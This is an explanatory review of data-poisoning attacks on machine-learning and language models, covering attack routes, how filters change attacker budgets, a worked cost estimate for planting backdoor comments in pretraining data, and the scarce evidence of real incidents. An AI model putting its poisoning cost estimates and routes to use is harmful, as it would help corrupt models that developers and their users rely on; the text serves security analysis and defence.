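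To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia visit articles in random order when making a snapshot, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch 90% of the malicious edits they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem.

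Prices and domain ownership have presumably changed since 2023, so the $60 estimate is a poor guide to the cost today. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Hashes also can't protect Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most language-model training sets, because no trusted original exists to compare it with. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three sites that feed misleading or meaningless pages to AI crawlers. One such page had also reached FineWeb, a filtered dataset ready for training.

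### Other ways in

The routes differ in what they let the attacker control:

| Route | What the attacker supplies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains | Images, but not their captions or labels | Hash checks |
| Edits before a snapshot | Text | Moderators and limits on editing |
| Comments on web pages | Short text on somebody else's page | Filters that discard most pages |
| Crowdsourced fine-tuning data | Whole examples, including the answers | Review of submissions |
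| Feed of malware samples | Files, but usually not their labels | The developer's own labelling |
| Shared dataset repository | Every sample and label | Persuading developers to use the dataset |
| Federated learning | Data or model updates from some devices | The number of devices |

Crowdsourcing gives outsiders unusually direct access to training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mixture of 100 poisons and 5,040 honest examples of mathematical problems and answers. Most of the filters caught none of the poisons, and the best missed the majority. The poisons passed because they looked like ordinary contributions. This attack aims to extract proprietary data from the model rather than to cause a misclassification, but poisons for other attacks might also look ordinary enough to pass.

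When a developer labels samples supplied by an attacker, the attack's effect depends heavily on whether those labels are correct. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes an attacker who slips altered malicious files into the stream of samples that a malware detector learns from. The detector's recall (the share of malware it catches) fell to as low as 86% when the files were labelled as harmless, but its performance stayed stable when they were labelled correctly. Suciu and colleagues showed, with a clean-label attack on a malware detector, that correct labels don't stop every attack.

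User feedback and submissions can be even easier to exploit, as in the attack on SpamBayes, where the attacker only had to send email.

Someone who uploads a complete dataset to a public repository controls everything in it. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists labelled datasets from unverified sources among the entry points for poisoning. Hashes don't help here, because they prove only that the files are the ones the uploader published. The attacker probably spends most of their effort making the dataset useful enough for developers to choose it.

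### The dispute over federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains it briefly on local data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison their data, and one who breaks into the software can return any update they choose, which researchers call model poisoning.

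Papers on indiscriminate attacks against federated learning commonly assume that the attacker controls 20–50% of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is absurd for a large service. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They propose assuming that attackers control at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. The attacker would also have to escape detection and keep up with changes to the app. They add that anybody with that much access could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud.

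They tested their limits on systems of 1,000 to 34,000 simulated devices, using improved attacks of their own. The table gives the accuracy when the server simply averages all updates:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

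Data poisoning has a small effect in federated learning partly because compromised devices seldom take part. If a server picks 50 devices per round and 0.1% of all devices are compromised, one appears in about every twentieth round, and updates from the other devices can repair the damage in between.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. Their figures support this for data poisoning but not for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on FEMNIST. They call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service. The evidence of robustness is stronger for servers that shrink unusually large updates before averaging. With simple defences of this kind, attacks from 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device may contribute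 also worked well against data poisoning.

Several of Shejwalkar and colleagues' assumptions can be challenged. Their limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised devices. They also assume that the service can keep out fake accounts, which could be much cheaper than phones. Most importantly, they studied only indiscriminate attacks. Backdoors and targeted attacks need far fewer poisons in ordinary training, so a federated system that resists a general loss of accuracy may still be vulnerable to a backdoor.

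### What filtering does to the budget

If an attack needs $n$ poisons in the final training set and each one survives filtering with probability $s$, the attacker has to place about $n/s$. A filter that removes half the poisons only doubles the work, while one that removes 99% multiplies it by 100. Measured rates differ enormously:

| Data and filter | Poisons removed | Poisons to place per survivor |
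|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, public code-curation pipeline | 6.4% | 1.07 |
| Image-text pairs, CLIPScore | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| Pages with poisoned comments, language-model pipeline | 94.5% | 18 |
| Heavily altered malware, group of detectors | 95.6% | 23 |
| Speech commands, clustering | 99% | 100 |

One service deliberately feeds faulty programs to AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% passed the filtering pipeline, almost the same as for real code (95.0%). The filters check a document's form but don't test whether a program works. For output from another kind of anti-crawler tool, a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that passed from 16% to 92%.

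CLIPScore, a common filter for web images, discards pairs whose image and caption don't match. The figure for CLIPScore is an average over 19 poisoned datasets in *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival filter. The rival caught at least 90% of the poisons in every dataset, so an attacker would have to place ten or more for each one that got through. The rival filter's developers made the comparison, and an attacker who knew about the filter might find a way round it.

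*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports how many poisons an attacker needs against a supervised classifier that recognises spoken commands. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. When the filter removed 99% of the poisons, 54 were left, so the attacker had placed about 5,400. The filter discarded no more than 8% of the clean recordings in any test. The malware filter discarded more, at 15.5% of the clean data.

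Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical items, so an attacker can't multiply the effect of one good poison by posting copies of it. Deduplication is less useful when the poison is a small part of a larger page. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicate documents had no effect on whether poisoned comments survived.

Developers of image models increasingly let another model select the training data. Gupta and Passerone describe how the pipeline for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, started with a small collection of trusted images and searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones. It kept 142 million, so an image chosen at random would have about a 12% chance of selection. Clean-label poisons may be selected more often because they can closely resemble the trusted images.

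Gupta and Passerone propose a detector to check such automatically selected data. It separated normal from altered images almost perfectly in their main tests but did worse on a subtler kind of alteration. The altered images were made to fool an already trained classifier, as in an evasion attack, and no model was trained on them. The results show that certain visible or statistical traces are detectable, but not how many working poisons would get past the detector, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of an attack.

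### A budget worked through

Graf and colleagues give enough figures to follow one attack from the web page to the training set. The attacker posts comments on other people's websites and hopes they end up in a language model's pre-training data. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

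Suppose the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The overall survival rate is 0.13%, so the attacker has to try about 186,000 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 186,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,300 |
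| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, because most pages have nowhere to put one. Graf and colleagues consider this number of attempts feasible with automated commenting. The filters remove pages with poisoned comments only slightly more often than pages with natural ones, since 5.5% of the former pass, compared with 7.2% of the latter. Most of the losses occur because the filters discard the whole page.

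The true number is probably higher. The simulation left out moderators and spam filters, and some sites accept comments only from registered users. All the pages came from Common Crawl, whereas a real attacker would waste some comments on pages the crawler never visits.

The length of the poisons could matter more than any of this. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents contained nearly 1,700 tokens each. If the backdoor depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs about 8,400 surviving comments instead of 250, and has to post more than 210,000. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents might also fail a quality filter that ordinary-looking comments pass. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poisons meant to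 produce nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the false or slanted claims.

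## Recorded attacks and what practitioners report

Planting poisons in some widely used datasets would have cost an attacker $1,000 or less. It is harder to establish whether anyone outside research has used poisons to change a model's predictions. Confirming a case requires evidence that someone deliberately altered data, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the altered data caused the model to make mistakes. The cases people usually cite lack evidence for at least one of these.

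### The usual examples

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues write that poisoning already happens in practice. Their best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay was designed to learn language from its conversations, and users deliberately fed it racist remarks until it tweeted similar ones. Microsoft apologised. Outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive tweets came from training, because some only echoed text that a user had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning.

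Cinà and colleagues also mention a Chinese and a Korean chatbot that went wrong in similar ways. Offensive output alone doesn't show that anyone attacked them, because a chatbot can pick up offensive language from ordinary conversations.

In another of their examples, extremists deliberately submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers", and Google's image search showed people these antisemitic results. A search engine can match a query to the text around an image without training a model on either. Unless Google also trained a model on those pictures, this was manipulation of a search index rather than data poisoning in the strict sense.

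Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter are closer to the definition of data poisoning, and to the attack on SpamBayes. If a filter learns from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, a spammer with many accounts can supply wrong labels. But nobody outside Google can tell whether these attempts worked without comparing the filter's error rate before and after them.

Manipulated samples on VirusTotal are even weaker evidence. One altered file could reach many developers' training sets, but its presence on VirusTotal doesn't show that any developer trained on it.

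More recently, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found misleading pages in Common Crawl. These pages show intent and access to training data, but not that any model became worse.

A chatbot can also repeat planted claims without having been trained on them. Many chatbots search the web to answer questions and add the pages they find to the prompt. A false page planted for that search changes the answer without changing the model's parameters, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the results. A manipulated answer is evidence of data poisoning only if it persists with web search switched off, and even then the model may have learned the claim from pages that nobody wrote to manipulate it.

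### Why few reports prove little

None of these cases includes a measurement of how much the data changed a model's predictions. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and other work presented as real-world. They found no example of poisoning by an attacker with partial or no knowledge of the victim model. They had excluded Tay because people carried out that attack by hand, which is an odd reason, since an attacker doesn't need an algorithm to corrupt training data.

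Victims have little reason to publish an incident. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and colleagues collected only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, and they note that reports usually lack crucial information about the company and the application.

Many victims would also never notice, because a successful targeted attack or backdoor looks like an ordinary model error. To confirm an attack, the developer would have to find the suspicious samples and retrain the model without them. The scarcity of reports could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that they are moderately common but well hidden.

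People can also mistake an ordinary fault for poisoning. One practitioner told researchers about a malware detector that got worse after a single malware family flooded its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, though it looked like poisoning.

### What companies fear and what they have seen

The usual source for the claim that companies fear poisoning most is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020). They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, went through a list of attacks, and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose backdoors. The published counts across all the attacks add up to 29 rather than 28, so at least one is slightly off.

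About a third of the organisations put poisoning first, but each picked only one attack and did not rank the rest. The sample leaned towards security, with ten cybersecurity companies. It included no start-ups, and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame influenced the answers, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. The interviewers worked for Microsoft, which developed Tay.

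Few organisations had acted on their fear of poisoning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems, and only six of the full 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about security worries before mentioning any particular attack. Their anonymous questionnaire reached 139 practitioners, mostly through direct messages and online communities. Practitioners mentioned poisoning seven times, more than any other attack on machine learning, but they mentioned conventional security problems such as access control 35 times. Poisoning thus seems much less pressing to practitioners when they haven't just been given a list that includes it.

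The same questionnaire gives the most direct evidence of incidents. When asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, 24 of the 139 respondents said yes. Most of their descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned conventional problems such as data breaches. Two described poisoning and three described evasion, though two of those three doubted that the evasion was intentional.

One of the two respondents mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondent said this harmed the models but gave no figures. This is the clearest account of deliberate poisoning in the survey, and it involved insiders with direct control of the labels.

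Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%. The number also excludes attacks that the respondents never discovered.

Practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach their data (14 replies), that the attack didn't apply to their use of machine learning (9), or that nobody would have a motive (8).

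### How much data outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed model. An attacker needs both kinds of access to plant a trigger and then use it.

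Inaccessible training data can still come from public sources, where an attacker could poison it before the company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

Grosse and colleagues compared the share of public data with the share that published attacks alter:

| Share of the training set | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Practitioners with this share of public data |
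|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | | | 30.3% |

"Poisoning" in this table means attacks on overall accuracy. The upper two figures for practitioners are estimated limits, because the answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers, and 20.7% of respondents skipped the question. Most papers assume that the attacker alters 10–30% of the training set. Few companies fall into that range, since they tend to use either a lot of public data or none.

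The comparison overstates attackers' control, because a single attacker controls only part of the data that comes from public sources. A company might take all its images from the web, while an outsider who buys a few lapsed domains might control only 0.01% of them.

However, comparing percentages makes backdoors look harder than they are. If 1% of a 100,000-sample fine-tuning set comes from public sources, that is 1,000 samples, and Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned samples for their German-language backdoor in a dataset of that size. The survey therefore gives much more reason to doubt attacks that aim to ruin a model's overall accuracy than to doubt backdoors.

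Companies also take on risk when they use models that others have trained. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and about a quarter didn't use any. Restricting access to their own data doesn't protect companies that fine-tune these models from poisoned data in the original developer's training set.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Most attacks that need a substitute model also need gradients to optimise the poisons. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simpler methods. An attacker wants a result, such as delivering a phishing page, and picks the easiest way to get it. The model is only one part of the system the attacker has to get past, and the attacker may not know it is there.

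Apruzzese and colleagues support this with three case studies. The first used a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which human experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades, and no evidence that the attackers had used gradients.

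The second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, which leaves few events for the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Attackers have to get past all four, and the system doesn't respond instantly, so they may not learn which layer stopped them.

The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of such attacks in queries, which ignores the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none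 counted human effort.

All three case studies concern evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incidents involving gradients. They admit that attackers may be computing gradients even if no one can prove it. The evidence has not improved much since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites them for the lack of any concrete case.

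The argument about cost should also apply to poisoning, and the results on backdoors support this. An attacker who uses a fixed trigger with a wrong label needs no gradients and, as Cinà and colleagues write in their shorter article, "virtually no knowledge" of the victim model. They consider such attacks practical for people short of time or resources.

An attacker can often use more poisoned samples instead of optimising a few. Selecting the four samples for the refusal backdoor in *Pick Your Poison* took 1,500 rounds of fine-tuning and testing, while Souly and colleagues did not optimise their 50 to 90 samples. The comparison is rough because the models and goals differed, but an attacker who can submit 90 samples as easily as four has little reason to optimise them.

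Getting hundreds of images into the training set and past the filters is harder than finding the computing power for an advanced attack, so computing power isn't what makes advanced attacks unattractive. Attackers who use simpler methods face the same difficulty. Using gradients becomes worthwhile when the attacker can't choose the labels, as with malware files that the developer labels, or when an input with a visible trigger would attract attention.

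The recorded cases fit the argument, since neither Tay's users nor the disgruntled labellers computed anything. But crude attacks are also the easiest to notice. Tay's tweets were public, whereas a single misclassified file would probably go unnoticed.

Raff and colleagues go further and advise most companies not to pay for robust models at all. In their simplest calculation, every error costs the same. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the fraction of predictions that somebody attacks. The robust model is worth having only if

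$$pA>z$$

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers target 1% of its predictions, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. Partition voting on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy from about 90% to 70%, so it would be worthwhile only if attackers targeted more than 22% of all predictions.

The answer is very different if attacked predictions do more damage than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge they can. A poisoner who chooses the target will tend to choose one where an error is especially damaging. If an attacked prediction does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the same formula, with the two kinds of error weighted separately, puts the threshold at about 0.03% of predictions.

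For poisoning, Raff and colleagues set $p$ close to zero, based on their own judgement rather than a measurement, and call the attack unrealistic or impractical for a typical company. They argue that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere, which is convincing for indiscriminate attacks but not for a backdoor that needs a few dozen samples. They also recommend that developers cryptographically sign each sample and its label so that any later change is detectable, but this would not catch a labeller who enters the wrong label before it is signed.
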